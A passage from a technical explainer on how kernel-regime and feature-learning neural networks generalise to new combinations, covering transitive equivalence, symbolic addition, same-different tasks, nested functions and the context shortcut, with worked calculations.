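| 3 | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ | only the first is from A, B, C | negative |
| 4 | −½ | ½ | ½ | −½ | only the second is from A, B, C | negative |

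For every pair, one unit's weighted sum is 1 and the other three are 0 or −1, so only one unit is active after the ReLU. The output is positive for all matching pairs and negative for all others. Each unit still adds up one value per item, but the ReLU sets negative sums to zero before the readout combines the units, which lets the network avoid the contradiction between the four inequalities. A kernel model also has ReLU units, but their random weights do not depend on the classes.

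According to Lippl and Stachenfeld, training finds such units because it favours a low total weight norm and few distinct features. On tasks like XOR, ReLU networks tend to learn a separate unit for each conjunction. In transitive equivalence, many conjunctions overlap, and one unit can serve several of them with a lower total weight norm than separate units would need.

Each shared unit in the table has 12 weights of size ½, so its weight vector has length √3, or about 1.73. A unit that responds only to the pair (A, B) has the same length, because it needs a weight of ½ for A in the first position and B in the second, and −½ for everything else. Four shared units handle all 36 pairs, whereas a network that stores its training pairs separately needs one unit of this length for each training pair.

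Sharing also produces the correct answer for new pairs. Suppose that A = B and B = C occur in training and A = C does not. Write u for a unit's weights in the first position and t for those in the second. If one unit gives a response of 1 to both training pairs, then

u(A) + t(B) = 1 and u(B) + t(C) = 1

The shortest weight vector that satisfies both equations sets all four weights to ½. For the new pair (A, C), the unit computes u(A) + t(C) = 1, the same as for the training pairs. With separate units, the units for (A, B) and (B, C) both compute ½ − ½ = 0 on the new pair, so neither detects the match.

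This argument relies on a general tendency of training, and Lippl and Stachenfeld do not prove that gradient descent must find the shared units. But in the trained networks, each hidden unit had identical weights for equivalent items, which supports the argument. Convolutional networks can also generalise on an image version of the task, at least when the two images are far enough apart.

Transitive ordering also involves chaining, but it needs no shared units of this kind, so networks solve the two tasks in different ways.

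### Symbolic addition

Feature learning removes part of the memorization leak in symbolic addition. In the first version of their paper, Lippl and Stachenfeld trained feature-learning networks on several sets of rows and columns from the table of sums:

- With the rows and columns for −4 and 4, every new pair lies inside the range of the training numbers. The networks showed no leak.
- With only the row and column for 0, every new pair lies outside the range. The networks underestimated the sums, much as kernel-regime networks do.
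- With the rows and columns for −2 and 2, the answers were accurate between −2 and 2 and too small outside.

A kernel model with S(1;2) = 0.4 would shrink the new sums to 0.8 of their value, whether the two training rows were −4 and 4 or −2 and 2.

The outputs of the feature-learning networks were still close to a sum of one value per number. A conjunction-wise additive function accounted for more than 99.2% of the variance in their outputs, and for more than 98.5% in networks with one to four hidden layers trained from σ = 0.1. Training did change their representations, however. Before training, the similarity between the representations of two inputs depended roughly on how many numbers the inputs shared. This pattern remained after training in the kernel regime but disappeared in the feature-learning regime.

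A network with two hidden units suggests why the range matters. Let one unit produce the positive sums and the other the negative ones, and consider the new pair (3, 2). If 4 is a training row, the unit for positive sums has to satisfy

u(3) + t(4) = 7, u(4) + t(2) = 6 and u(4) + t(4) = 8

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives u(3) + t(2) = 5, which is correct. If 0 is the only training row, the unit must satisfy u(3) + t(0) = 3 and u(0) + t(2) = 2, so its output for the new pair is 5 − (u(0) + t(0)).

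The value of u(0) + t(0) can be nonzero despite the training pair (0, 0), because the two units can cancel each other on that pair. A positive value reduces the weight norm, since the weights for 0 then contribute part of every sum. If the units mirror each other and each outputs zero on training sums of the opposite sign, the minimum-norm weights have u(0) = t(0) = 1.11. The network then outputs 2.78 instead of 5.

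The two-unit explanation is incomplete. It implies that training on the rows for −2 and 2 would also give the exact answer for (3, 4), but the real networks fell short of that answer.

### Same or different

In transitive equivalence, the network has seen every item before. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) uses a harder test, in which the network has to judge whether two items it has never seen are the same. This goes beyond compositional generalisation in the sense used so far, because the components are new.

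Each item, which they call a symbol, is a random vector of d numbers. The training set uses only L different symbols. Half of its pairs contain the same symbol twice and half contain two different ones. The test pairs consist of freshly drawn symbols. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, receives the two vectors side by side as x, and computes

f(x) = (a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + a₂·max(0, w₂·x) + …) ÷ (γ·√d)

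A positive output means "same". The parameter γ, which Tong and Pehlevan call the learning richness, is the inverse of an output multiplier, so a large γ favours feature learning. They scale the learning rate with γ². The richest networks have γ = 1, and those with γ = 0.00001 are close to the kernel regime.

#### The solution with parallel and antiparallel weights

Tong and Pehlevan begin by building a solution by hand from four units. Each unit's weight vector has one half for the first symbol and one for the second. Let s be the sum of the numbers in the first symbol, and s′ the sum for the second. Two units have parallel halves, which means that the halves point in the same direction, and together they compute |s + s′|. The other two have antiparallel halves, which point in opposite directions, and together they compute |s − s′|. The output is

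|s + s′| − ρ·|s − s′|

where ρ is the size of the negative readout weights relative to the positive ones. If the symbols are the same, the second term vanishes and the output is positive. If they differ, both absolute values have the same distribution, so the negative term needs a large ρ to win reliably. The probability of a correct answer on a "different" pair is (2/π)·arctan ρ, which is 50% for ρ = 1, 94% for ρ = 10 and 99% for ρ = 100.

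These units have the same pattern of signs as the four in the table for transitive equivalence, but here the signs depend only on how a unit's two halves relate to each other, not on classes the network has to learn item by item. The solution therefore carries over to symbols the network has never seen.

A short calculation shows why feature learning leads to such weights. Call the two halves v and v′. Before the ReLU, a unit computes v·z + v′·z for a symbol z paired with itself, and v·z + v′·z′ for two different symbols. Averaged over random symbols, the square of this quantity is larger for "same" pairs by

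2·(v·v′) ÷ d

For a weight vector of fixed length, this difference is largest when v = v′ and most negative when v = −v′. Correspondingly, Tong and Pehlevan prove that in the solution that maximises the average margin, with infinitely many symbols and examples, units with a positive readout have parallel halves and units with a negative readout have antiparallel ones. Their theorem replaces the ReLU with squaring and fixes the readout weights, so it does not directly cover the networks they trained. Those networks still developed the predicted weights, and their negative readouts were generally larger in magnitude than their positive ones.

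#### How many symbols each regime needs

Tong and Pehlevan estimate how many symbols a feature-learning network needs by approximating training as a running sum. Each half of a unit's weight vector is a combination of the training symbols. When a pair activates the unit, training adds the pair to the weights if the pair's label agrees with the sign of the readout, and subtracts it otherwise.

For a unit with a positive readout, a "same" pair raises the tally for its symbol in both halves, whereas a "different" pair lowers the tallies of two symbols, one in each half. A third of the pairs containing a given symbol are "same" and two thirds are "different", so the gains and losses would balance if every pair activated the unit. But the unit is inactive for some "different" pairs, so some symbols gain steadily in both halves and others lose in both, and the halves become parallel. The derivation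 assumes an average rate of ½ for these losses, and simulations of the tally gave 0.51.

From this approximation they obtain a formula for the accuracy on new symbols:

½ + ½·Φ(√(2·(L² − L) ÷ (13·(π − 2))))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula gives 91% for three training symbols, 97% for five and 99.99% for ten. A separate derivation gives 75% for two symbols. The formula's derivation is heuristic, but its results agreed closely with the accuracy of the richest networks. The formula does not include the dimension d, and changing d made no difference to those networks' accuracy.

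In the kernel regime, a network cannot align the two halves, v and v′, of each weight vector. Two random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so v·v′ is small compared with the lengths of the halves. A random unit therefore responds only slightly differently to "same" and "different" pairs, and the readout has to combine many weak signals, which become weaker as d grows.

Tong and Pehlevan prove that the test error of an infinitely wide network in the kernel regime is at most of the order of exp(−L/d²), so a number of symbols L proportional to d² is sufficient. One way to see where d² comes from is to count the products of one coordinate from each of two symbols, of which there are d². The similarity between symbols z and z′ depends on z·z′, the sum of the d products of matching coordinates. A model with fixed, unspecific features has to learn from examples that these d products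 matter and the other d² − d do not. The theorem does not prove that kernel models need this many symbols, but Tong and Pehlevan's simulations showed a similar dependence on d.

Kernel models can solve the task despite failing on transitive equivalence because the inputs differ. At most d vectors in d dimensions can be perpendicular to one another, so when there are many more symbols than dimensions, the symbols' vectors must overlap. A new symbol then resembles many familiar ones to some degree, and the kernel model can use these resemblances. In transitive equivalence, the input slots rule out these resemblances.

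Tong and Pehlevan relate the two kinds of behaviour to a distinction from animal research. Some animals learn same-different tasks slowly and remain sensitive to irrelevant details of the images, while others seem to learn the relation itself. The dimension d is one such detail, because it doesn't affect whether two symbols are the same.

They also added noise to the symbols, so that two copies of the same symbol were no longer identical. For comparison, they calculated the best possible accuracy for an observer who assumes that symbols can be anything, and for one who assumes that every symbol comes from the training set. With enough training symbols, the feature-learning networks reached the first observer's accuracy at every noise level. Networks closer to the kernel regime tended to level off below it, though at high noise they still did better than the second observer.

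#### Images

Tong and Pehlevan then tried the same kind of network on three image tasks, each with test patterns, shapes or classes that had not appeared in training.

| Task | What counts as "same" | Result of stronger feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| PSVRT | Two blocks with the same bit pattern, in any position | Fewer training patterns needed; perfect accuracy at every image size tested |
| Pentomino | Two shapes made of five squares that match after rotation | Fewer training shapes needed; accuracy fell somewhat in larger images |
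| CIFAR-100 | Two photographs of the same class of object | Generally better with few training classes, but the richest network did worst |

Larger images contain more empty space, which is irrelevant to the answer. On both tasks with artificial images, accuracy fell faster as images grew in networks closer to the kernel regime. Earlier researchers had found that a simple network stayed at chance on Pentomino unless it first learned from easier examples. Tong and Pehlevan's networks did not need the easier examples when feature learning was strong enough.

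The weights again resembled the theoretical solution. In PSVRT, units with a positive readout had the same weights in every region of the image, and some units with a negative readout had opposite weights in neighbouring regions. The kernel-regime networks had no such visible structure.

For the photographs, the network received features from VGG-19, a convolutional network already trained on other images, instead of raw pixels. Tong and Pehlevan suspect that the richest network overfitted the limited number of training images and classes. They did not test this explanation, but at γ = 0.1, the next-richest setting, units with positive readouts did tend towards parallel halves and units with negative readouts towards antiparallel halves.

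### Functions nested in functions

Some theorists use "compositional" differently, to describe target functions built by nesting other functions, as in f(g(h(x))). They draw test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs and hold out no combinations. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) compares kernel models with the best possible learning method on these nested targets.

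Their main example starts from a function with a single peak,

τ(z) = 2·max(0, z) − 4·max(0, z − ½)

which rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at z = 1. Applying τ to its own output gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number. With q nested copies, the result is a sawtooth with 2^(q−1) peaks. A network needs only q layers of two ReLU units to compute it, so ten layers are enough for 512 peaks.

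A kernel model handles this target badly because it is biased towards smooth functions. For inputs on a circle, the tangent kernel's features are waves, and the strength of a wave with k oscillations falls off as 1/k². Fitting such a wave therefore takes a squared norm proportional to k². Making the underlying network deeper does not change this exponent, which numerical checks confirmed to within 1% for depths from 2 to 10.

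Ganguli and Constantinescu derive from this that kernel regression needs at least on the order of 4^q examples. The best possible method for networks of this size needs at most about q⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, their proof applies a worst-case bound for all functions of a given norm to this particular sawtooth. Standard error rates for kernel regression with a 1/k² spectrum suggest that a number closer to 2^q is enough at a fixed accuracy. That is still exponential, but it overtakes q⁴ only beyond q = 16, compared with q = 4 for 4^q.

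The result also does not show that feature learning solves the task, since the best possible method need not be gradient descent. Once the sawtooth had about five or more nested copies, every trained network failed to learn it and predicted the average value instead, whatever the width, depth or optimiser. *Position* (2025), which argues for a theory of deep learning based on nested functions, makes the general point that a nested function can be easy to represent but infeasible to learn from examples. It bases this on a hardness result from cryptography, and notes that partial supervision or a suitable architecture can make learning feasible.

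Kernel models also have no general disadvantage on nested functions. Ganguli and Constantinescu prove that the exponential gap disappears if the target is smooth. In their experiments with slowly oscillating cosines, kernel regression and ordinary networks both learned well, and kernel regression had the smaller error with 5,000 examples.

The experiment in the table uses sparse parity, a target that gradient descent can learn. The input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the target is the product of k of them. The network is not given the positions of those k numbers. For k = 2, the target is the XOR of two inputs, and the rest are irrelevant. The table shows the test errors of kernel regression and of a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 512 units. Always predicting the average gives an error of 1.

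| Inputs (d) | Relevant inputs (k) | Training examples | Kernel error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 0.00028 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

Sparse parity also tests new combinations of familiar parts. Thirty binary inputs can form about a billion lists, so almost every test list is new, although each of its parts has appeared many times in training.

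The kernel model fails here for a different reason than on transitive equivalence. All 16 combinations of the four relevant values occur in training, so a conjunction-wise additive function can represent the rule. But the kernel gives the same salience to all 27,405 ways of choosing four inputs out of 30. Ganguli and Constantinescu estimate that it needs on the order of d^k examples, which is 810,000 for d = 30 inputs and k = 4 relevant ones. A feature-learning network can align its hidden units with the four relevant inputs, and earlier theoretical work proves that gradient descent can learn sparse parities in this way.

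## What is the context shortcut, and when does a kernel model take it?

In the context-dependence task of Lippl and Stachenfeld, a cue changes which feature matters, whereas in sparse parity the same few inputs matter in every example. A kernel model can represent this context-dependent rule, but whether it learns the rule depends on its representation and on which combinations are missing from the training set.

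### The task

Each input, or trial, has three components: a context cue with two possible values and two features with six possible values each. This makes 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 trials. Three values of each feature belong to one category and three to the other. In context 1 the correct answer is the category of feature 1, and in context 2 it is the category of feature 2.

Suppose objects come in six colours and six shapes, on a light or dark background. The three warm colours and three round shapes stand for "yes", and the three cool colours and three angular shapes stand for "no". The correct answer depends only on colour when the background is light and only on shape when it is dark. Each colour and shape has its own input slot, so nothing in the input marks the warm colours as belonging together.

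| Object | Answer on a light background | Answer on a dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and round | yes | yes |
| Warm and angular | yes | no |
| Cool and angular | no | no |
| Cool and round | no | yes |

All test trials come from the last row. CD-3 holds out all nine pairs of a cool colour and a round shape, CD-2 holds out four of them (two colours with two shapes), and CD-1 holds out one. Each pair is held out on both backgrounds, so it gives two test trials.

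Across all 72 trials, the background alone does not predict the answer, because each background has 18 trials with "yes" and 18 with "no". Holding out cool round objects upsets this balance by removing only "no" trials from the light background and only "yes" trials from the dark one. In CD-3, 18 of the 27 remaining trials on a light background have the answer "yes", and 18 of the 27 on a dark background have the answer "no".

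A model can therefore get two thirds of the CD-3 training trials right by answering "yes" on a light background and "no" on a dark one. This rule, the context shortcut, gives the wrong answer on every held-out trial, because those are the trials that would have balanced the two answers.

| | CD-1 | CD-2 | CD-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out feature pairs | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Training trials | 70 | 64 | 54 |
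| Test trials | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Training accuracy from context alone | 18/35 (51%) | 9/16 (56%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| Training accuracy from one feature alone | 53/70 (76%) | 25/32 (78%) | 5/6 (83%) |
| Test accuracy from context alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Test accuracy from one feature alone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Context is the weakest of the three cues in every version. A model that always followed colour would do better in training than one that always followed context, and it would still get half the test trials right. But colour and shape disagree on every test trial, so they cancel out if a model gives them equal weight. Even a weak preference based on context can then determine the answer.

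### The rule as a sum

The sum that solves the task uses only conjunctions of the context with a feature:

f(context, colour, shape) = g(context, colour) + h(context, shape)

On a light background, g is 1 for warm colours and −1 for cool ones, and h is 0. On a dark background, g is 0, and h is 1 for round shapes and −1 for angular ones. The answer is "yes" when g + h is positive. For a cool round object, the sum is −1 on a light background and 1 on a dark one, which gives the correct answers, "no" and "yes".

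Even in CD-3, where blue circles never appear in training, a model can learn the rule. It can learn the value for blue on a light background from blue angular objects, and the value for a circle on a dark background from warm-coloured circles.

However, a kernel model can also assign values to the background alone, to each colour and shape, and to each complete training trial. Training favours a small sum of squared readout weights, which tends to spread the weights over everything that helps predict the labels.

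### A misleading cue in the smallest case

Lippl and Stachenfeld show the effect of this spreading by adding a misleading cue to their minimal example of the memorization leak. Suppose the answer depends only on colour, where red means "yes" (1) and blue means "no" (−1). The model learns from a red circle and a blue circle, and is then tested on a blue square. Two inputs have similarity 1 if they are identical, S = S(1;2) if they share one component, and 0 if they share none.

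As before, the leak shrinks the output for the new input, here to −0.67 for S = 0.4.

Lippl and Stachenfeld also study a version called partial exposure, which adds a red square with the answer "yes" to the training set. They call the version without the red square "invariance". In partial exposure, the only square in training has the answer "yes", so shape becomes a shortcut. Answering "yes" for squares and "no" for circles is right for two of the three training examples but wrong for the blue square, which is not in the training set.

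Fitting the three examples with S = 0.4 gives them these weights in the dual form:

| Training example | Answer | Weight | Similarity to the blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1.59 | 0.4 |
| Red square | 1 | 0.41 | 0.4 |

The output for the blue square is 0.4 × (−1.59 + 0.41) = −0.47. In general, the margin (the output multiplied by the correct label) is

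2S² ÷ (1 − 2S²)

compared with S ÷ (1 − S) without the shortcut. One additional training example with a correct label has therefore lowered the margin from 0.67 to 0.47. A representation without a conjunctive part, S = 0.5, has a margin of 1 in both cases.

The shortcut can reverse the model's answer on context dependence, but on partial exposure it only weakens the answer, because the margin is positive for any S above zero.

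### What Lippl and Stachenfeld found

Lippl and Stachenfeld set the similarities between inputs directly, instead of building a network for each case, to cover every compositionally structured representation. With three components, there are three saliences, S1 for each single component, S2 for each pair and S3 for the complete trial. Because 3·S1 + 3·S2 + S3 = 1, two of them determine the third, and a two-dimensional plot can show all possible representations.

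On each version of the task, every model had a test accuracy of either 0% or 100%, because the task is symmetric. Exchanging two held-out colours or two held-out shapes leaves the training set unchanged, as does exchanging the backgrounds, the roles of the two features and the two answers all at once. These exchanges can turn any held-out trial into any other, so a kernel model has the same margin on every held-out trial and gets them either all right or all wrong.

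On CD-3, the models generalised only when S2 was high relative to S1. On CD-1 and CD-2, they generalised with all representations except those with very low S2. S1, S2 and S3 vary with a random network's depth and the nonlinearity of its units, so success on CD-3 was highly sensitive to both. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity could explain why researchers disagree about the value of disentangled representations, which code each component separately. Small choices in an experiment may determine whether such a representation appears to help.

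To find out how the unsuccessful models arrived at their answers, they divided the values in each model's sum into five groups and compared their average absolute size:

- the context with the feature that matters in that context, which is what the correct rule uses
- the context with the feature that does not matter
- either feature alone, or the two features together
- the context alone
- the full conjunction of all three components

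Models that failed on CD-3 had large values for the context alone and for the full conjunction. Lippl and Stachenfeld conclude that these models use the context to answer the two thirds of training trials where it works and memorize the rest. Memorized values don't apply to new trials, so the models still use the context shortcut there. On CD-2, the context gives the right answer on only 9/16 of the training trials. The shortcut would require more memorization, so the model favors the context–feature pairs of the correct rule unless their salience is very low.

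### A majority vote fits CD-3 without memorizing

The explanation fits the measured values, but a model can fail on CD-3 without memorizing anything. Lippl and Stachenfeld do not give the following calculation. A model could score a light background, a warm colour and a round shape as 1 each, score a dark background, a cool colour and an angular shape as −1 each, and answer "yes" if the total is positive.

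For warm round and cool angular objects, colour and shape agree, so they form the majority and give the right answer on both backgrounds. For warm angular objects, colour and shape indicate opposite answers, so the background determines the majority, which is correctly "yes" on a light background and "no" on a dark one. The majority therefore classifies all 54 training trials of CD-3 correctly.

For cool round objects, colour and shape again cancel out, so the background determines the output. The model answers "yes" on a light background and "no" on a dark one, which is wrong on all 18 test trials.

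Context alone predicts only two thirds of the CD-3 labels, but context and the two features together predict all of them without any conjunctions. A linear readout from the input slots can therefore reach perfect training accuracy even though it cannot solve the task.

Unlike CD-3, CD-1 and CD-2 have training sets that no sum of component values can fit, because they keep some cool round objects. Even one such object rules out a fit, because its output must be higher on a dark background than on a light one, while the reverse holds for a warm angular object. The value for "dark" would have to be both higher and lower than the value for "light". The majority vote gets 54 of 70 training trials right on CD-1 and 54 of 64 on CD-2.

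A kernel model trained on CD-1 or CD-2 must therefore use conjunctions of some kind. If pairs are salient enough, the model relies mostly on context–feature pairs, which carry over to the held-out trials. If S2 is very low, the model must rely on the full conjunction, and the explanation in terms of context plus memorized exceptions applies directly.

### When does an exact fit generalise?

A second calculation, done by hand and also not in the paper, gives an exact condition for success on CD-3. It assumes that training fits the labels 1 and −1 exactly, as gradient descent on the squared error does when run to convergence.

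The dual form has one weight for each of the 54 training trials, but symmetry leaves only three unknowns. On a light background, let p be the weight of each trial with a warm round object, q with a warm angular object and r with a cool angular object. Exchanging the backgrounds, the features and the answers shows that the corresponding weights on a dark background are −r, −q and −p.

The theorem's sum then gives the output for every kind of trial. For a cool round object on a light background, it is

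9·S1·(p + q + r) + 3·S2·(p + r)

The first term comes from the background alone and the second from the pairs of background and feature. The values for colour and shape cancel. The correct answer is "no", so the output has to be negative.

Two training conditions involve the same quantities. On a light background, warm round objects must have an output of 1 and cool angular objects an output of −1. Adding these two equations gives

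(18·S1 + 6·S2)·(p + q + r) + S3·(p + r) = 0

We can use this to replace p + r in the output for the new trial, which becomes

9·(p + q + r)·(S1·S3 − 2·S2·(3·S1 + S2)) ÷ S3

The equation for warm angular objects ensures that p + q + r is positive. An exact fit therefore answers the held-out trials correctly if and only if

S1·S3 < 2·S2·(3·S1 + S2)

Only the pairs can make this condition true. If S2 is zero and the other saliences are not, the model always takes the shortcut. If S3 is close to zero, even a small S2 is enough to meet the condition. For one random ReLU layer, the left side is about 0.005 and the right side about 0.10, so the condition holds by a wide margin.

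This is surprising because Lippl and Stachenfeld found that CD-3 requires a high S2 relative to S1, and S2 is only about a fifth of S1 for this representation. The results differ because they use different criteria for what counts as a fit.

### Exact labels and largest margins

The majority vote produces totals of 3 and 1 on trials with the answer "yes", and −3 and −1 on trials with the answer "no". The sign of the total classifies every trial correctly, but totals of 3 and −3 do not match the labels, which are 1 and −1. A model that must fit the labels exactly has to correct these totals with conjunctions, and when S3 is small, most of the correction comes from the pairs.

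Lippl and Stachenfeld fitted their kernel models with support vector methods. For classification, these find the smallest readout that gives every training trial a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Higher scores carry no penalty, so the majority vote is a valid solution, and it is the optimal one if the representation codes only single components. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss favours the same solution.

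The calculation for exact labels extends to this case. As long as S3 is less than about 4.7 times S1, warm round objects on a light background have scores above 1, and their weight p drops to zero. Solving the two remaining equations gives the condition

18·S1² < S2·(15·S1 + 9·S2 + S3)

This requires S2 to be at least about 0.7 to 0.8 times S1, consistent with what Lippl and Stachenfeld found. If S3 is much larger, every training trial has a score of exactly 1 and the earlier condition applies.

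The table compares the two ways of fitting for several random networks, assuming infinitely wide layers without bias terms. The last two columns show the margin on the held-out trials, which is positive if the answers are correct. Rectified quadratic units output the square of max(0, u). Lippl and Stachenfeld used the two three-layer networks as examples when comparing the five groups.

| Random layers | S1 | S2 | S3 | Margin, exact labels | Margin, support vector classification |
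|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ReLU layer | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.80 | −0.56 |
| 3 ReLU layers | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| 10 ReLU layers | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 3 rectified quadratic layers | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The choice of loss can decide whether a kernel model generalises on CD-3. With one or three ReLU layers, the same representation and training data lead to correct answers under one loss and to the shortcut under the other.

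With three ReLU layers and support vector classification, the model wrongly answers "yes" for a cool round object on a light background. The background contributes 0.47, the colour −0.55, the shape 0.55, and the pair of background and colour −0.26. These add up to about 0.2, and a positive total means "yes". The model has learned part of the correct rule, since the pair's contribution favours "no", but that contribution is too small to outweigh the background's.

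Ten ReLU layers are enough to make the pairs nearly as salient as single components, which explains the small positive margin. As depth increases further, S3 approaches 1 while S1 and S2 shrink towards zero. Eventually S1·S3 exceeds the right side of the first condition, and the margins become negative again, though very small.

### Regularisation favours the shortcut

In practice, people often do not fit the labels exactly. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of squared readout weights to the squared error, and accepts some training error in return for smaller weights. In the hand calculation for exact labels, this adds λ to S3 wherever it appears in the training equations, and the condition for success becomes

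S1·(S3 + λ) < 2·S2·(3·S1 + S2)

λ is in the same normalised units as the saliences. Adding a penalty shifts the answers on held-out trials in the same direction as making the full conjunction more salient, because in both cases the model doesn't have to use the rule to fit the hard training trials. For one random ReLU layer, the answers switch from correct to wrong when λ exceeds about 0.34. For any representation with nonzero S1, the answers switch at some λ.

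Cheng and Lippl found a similar effect in transitive ordering with an exception. Stronger regularisation or more salient conjunctions can make item 7, which comes after the loop, outrank item 3, which comes before it. They point out that this kind of regularisation usually improves accuracy on new inputs that resemble the training data. These ranking errors became much more likely when they lengthened the ordered parts of the list, while lengthening the loop had a weaker effect.

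Salient conjunctions can hurt in transitive ordering and help on CD-3 because the two tasks contain different kinds of conjunction. Transitive ordering has only two components, so its only conjunction is the full one, which never carries over to a new pair. Context dependence also has partial conjunctions, and those that pair the context with a feature recur in the held-out trials. Generalisation depends on how salient these reusable conjunctions are compared with the single components and the full conjunction.

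### Representations from existing image models

Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested context dependence on the 1,800 image models from their symbolic addition experiment, whose representations are only partly compositionally structured. They trained a linear readout either directly on each model's fixed representation or on a random ReLU layer above it. The object had one of two shapes, which served as the context and determined whether the object's horizontal or vertical position decided the answer.

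Each position had four possible values instead of six. When Lippl and Stachenfeld held out the entire block of four position pairs, as in CD-3, context alone again gave the right answer on two thirds of the training trials, and most models scored below chance on the held-out pairs. When they held out a single pair, context alone gave the right answer on only 8 of 15 training trials, and most models scored above chance.

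Accuracy was low overall, perhaps because these models barely represent shape. But even a readout that had learned nothing about the rule should score about 50%. Consistently lower scores suggest that a misleading cue influenced the answers, and Lippl and Stachenfeld suspect the context shortcut. However, they report only accuracies for this experiment, not how much context and features each contributed to the answers.

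## Do ReLU networks that learn features avoid the context shortcut?

The feature-learning ReLU networks that Lippl and Stachenfeld trained did not generalise on CD-3, although such a network could in principle solve it with only four hidden units. One unit would respond to warm colours on a light background, one to cool colours on a light background, one to round shapes on a dark background and one to angular shapes on a dark background. The training set includes every pairing of a background with a colour or a shape, so it contains what the network needs to build these units.

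### The result

The networks have 1,000 hidden units, and their initial weights have a typical size of σ·√(2/1000). This is about 0.045 in the kernel regime (σ = 1) and about 0.000000045 in the feature-learning regime (σ = 10⁻⁶). In the second case, the hidden units' weights have to grow from almost zero.

Lippl and Stachenfeld report that the feature-learning networks generalised consistently on CD-1 and CD-2 but not on CD-3. They also report that the networks' outputs were perfectly conjunction-wise additive, and they attribute the failure on CD-3 to the context shortcut.

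The published account of this experiment consists of only two sentences and one figure in an appendix, plus a remark in another appendix that an additive function describes the networks well. The figure shows fitted coefficients for networks of depth one to four, but the passage gives no test accuracies.

Lippl and Stachenfeld trained the same kind of network from large and from small initial weights for transitive equivalence and symbolic addition. For context dependence, they report no matched runs in the kernel regime, so the available comparison is with their kernel models.

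### How the additivity analysis works

To find out whether a network's outputs are conjunction-wise additive, Lippl and Stachenfeld try to reproduce them with a linear regression:

1. They create one indicator for every component value and every conjunction, which is 1 when the trial contains it and 0 otherwise. Context dependence has 14 single values, 60 pairs and 72 complete trials, so there are 146 indicators.
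2. They remove the indicators that are always 0 in training. On CD-3, these are 9 pairs of colour and shape and 18 complete trials, which leaves 119.
3. They fit the network's outputs on all 72 trials, including the held-out ones, as a weighted sum of the remaining indicators.

The share of the variance that this sum explains (R²) measures additivity, and a value of 1 means that the outputs are perfectly additive.

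This test is weaker than it may seem, because only the held-out trials can reveal a departure from additivity. Each training trial has its own indicator, so the regression can match any training output. CD-1 has one held-out trial per background, which the regression can also always match, so every network scores 1. On CD-3, the nine held-out outputs for each background form a 3-by-3 table, which the regression must fit with one value per colour plus one value per shape. A network that gives all nine objects the same output passes, whether that output is right or wrong.

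The evidence for the shortcut therefore comes from the fitted coefficients, which Lippl and Stachenfeld sort into the same five groups as for the kernel models. On CD-3, the coefficients suggest that the networks rely on the context cue.

These coefficients are not unique, because there are 119 of them for only 72 outputs. For example, adding 1 to the coefficient for "light" and subtracting 1 from the coefficient for each of the six pairs of "light" with a colour leaves every output unchanged. The apparent size of the context group therefore depends partly on which solution the regression returns. Accuracy on the held-out trials would be a useful additional check, because it distinguishes a network that follows the context from one that guesses.

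### Kernel models can do better

Kernel models in which the pairs are salient enough pass the test that these networks fail, even with support vector classification. A feature-learning network can make the same pairs salient by changing its hidden units, but the CD-3 training labels don't force it to.

A fairer comparison would use the same architecture in both regimes. We can estimate the kernel-regime network's behaviour by hand, using the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. We assume that the network has no bias terms and that the initial weights of both layers have the same typical size. This gives saliences of 0.23 for each single component, 0.07 for each pair and 0.09 for the complete trial.

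| Method of fitting | Margin on held-out trials of CD-3 | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact labels | 0.48 | all correct |
| Support vector classification | −0.37 | all wrong |

With squared error, the network with large initial weights should therefore succeed where Lippl and Stachenfeld found that networks with small initial weights fail. With the logistic loss, this network should also take the shortcut if it stays in the kernel regime. Lippl and Stachenfeld do not say in their methods section which loss they used for the ReLU networks, so we cannot tell which comparison applies to their published result.

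### A possible reason for the failure

Lippl and Stachenfeld do not explain how training leads a feature-learning network to the shortcut. The explanation below is a conjecture based on hand calculations.

When the initial weights are tiny, the output is close to zero on every trial, so the error on each trial is proportional to its label (1 for "yes" and −1 for "no"). Gradient descent then moves a unit's input weights towards the average of label times input over the trials that activate the unit, or away from this average if the unit's readout weight is negative.

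For a unit that is active on all trials of CD-3, we only need to count labels. The light background appears in 18 trials with the answer "yes" and 9 with "no", so its slot has an average of 9/54. Red appears in 9 trials with "yes" and 3 with "no", which gives 6/54. The other slots work the same way:

| | CD-1 | CD-2 | CD-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (+) and dark (−) | ±1/70 | ±4/64 | ±9/54 |
| Warm or round (+) and cool or angular (−) | ±6/70 | ±6/64 | ±6/54 |
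| Training trials that this direction classifies correctly | 54 of 70 | 54 of 64 | 54 of 54 |
| Test trials that it classifies correctly | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 18 |

On CD-3, a warm angular object on a light background scores 9 + 6 − 6 = 9, and a cool angular one scores 9 − 6 − 6 = −3, both with the correct sign. A cool round object on a light background scores 9 − 6 + 6 = 9, which gives the wrong answer, "yes". The direction is a weighted form of the majority vote described earlier, and it arises from the first steps of training without any search for a rule.

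Real ReLU units are active on only some of the trials, but this changes little. A unit with a positive readout can settle into a direction that matches the average over exactly those trials that activate it. On CD-3, one such direction has these relative weights:

- 3 for light and 0 for dark
- 2 for each warm colour and each round shape
- −1 for each cool colour and each angular shape

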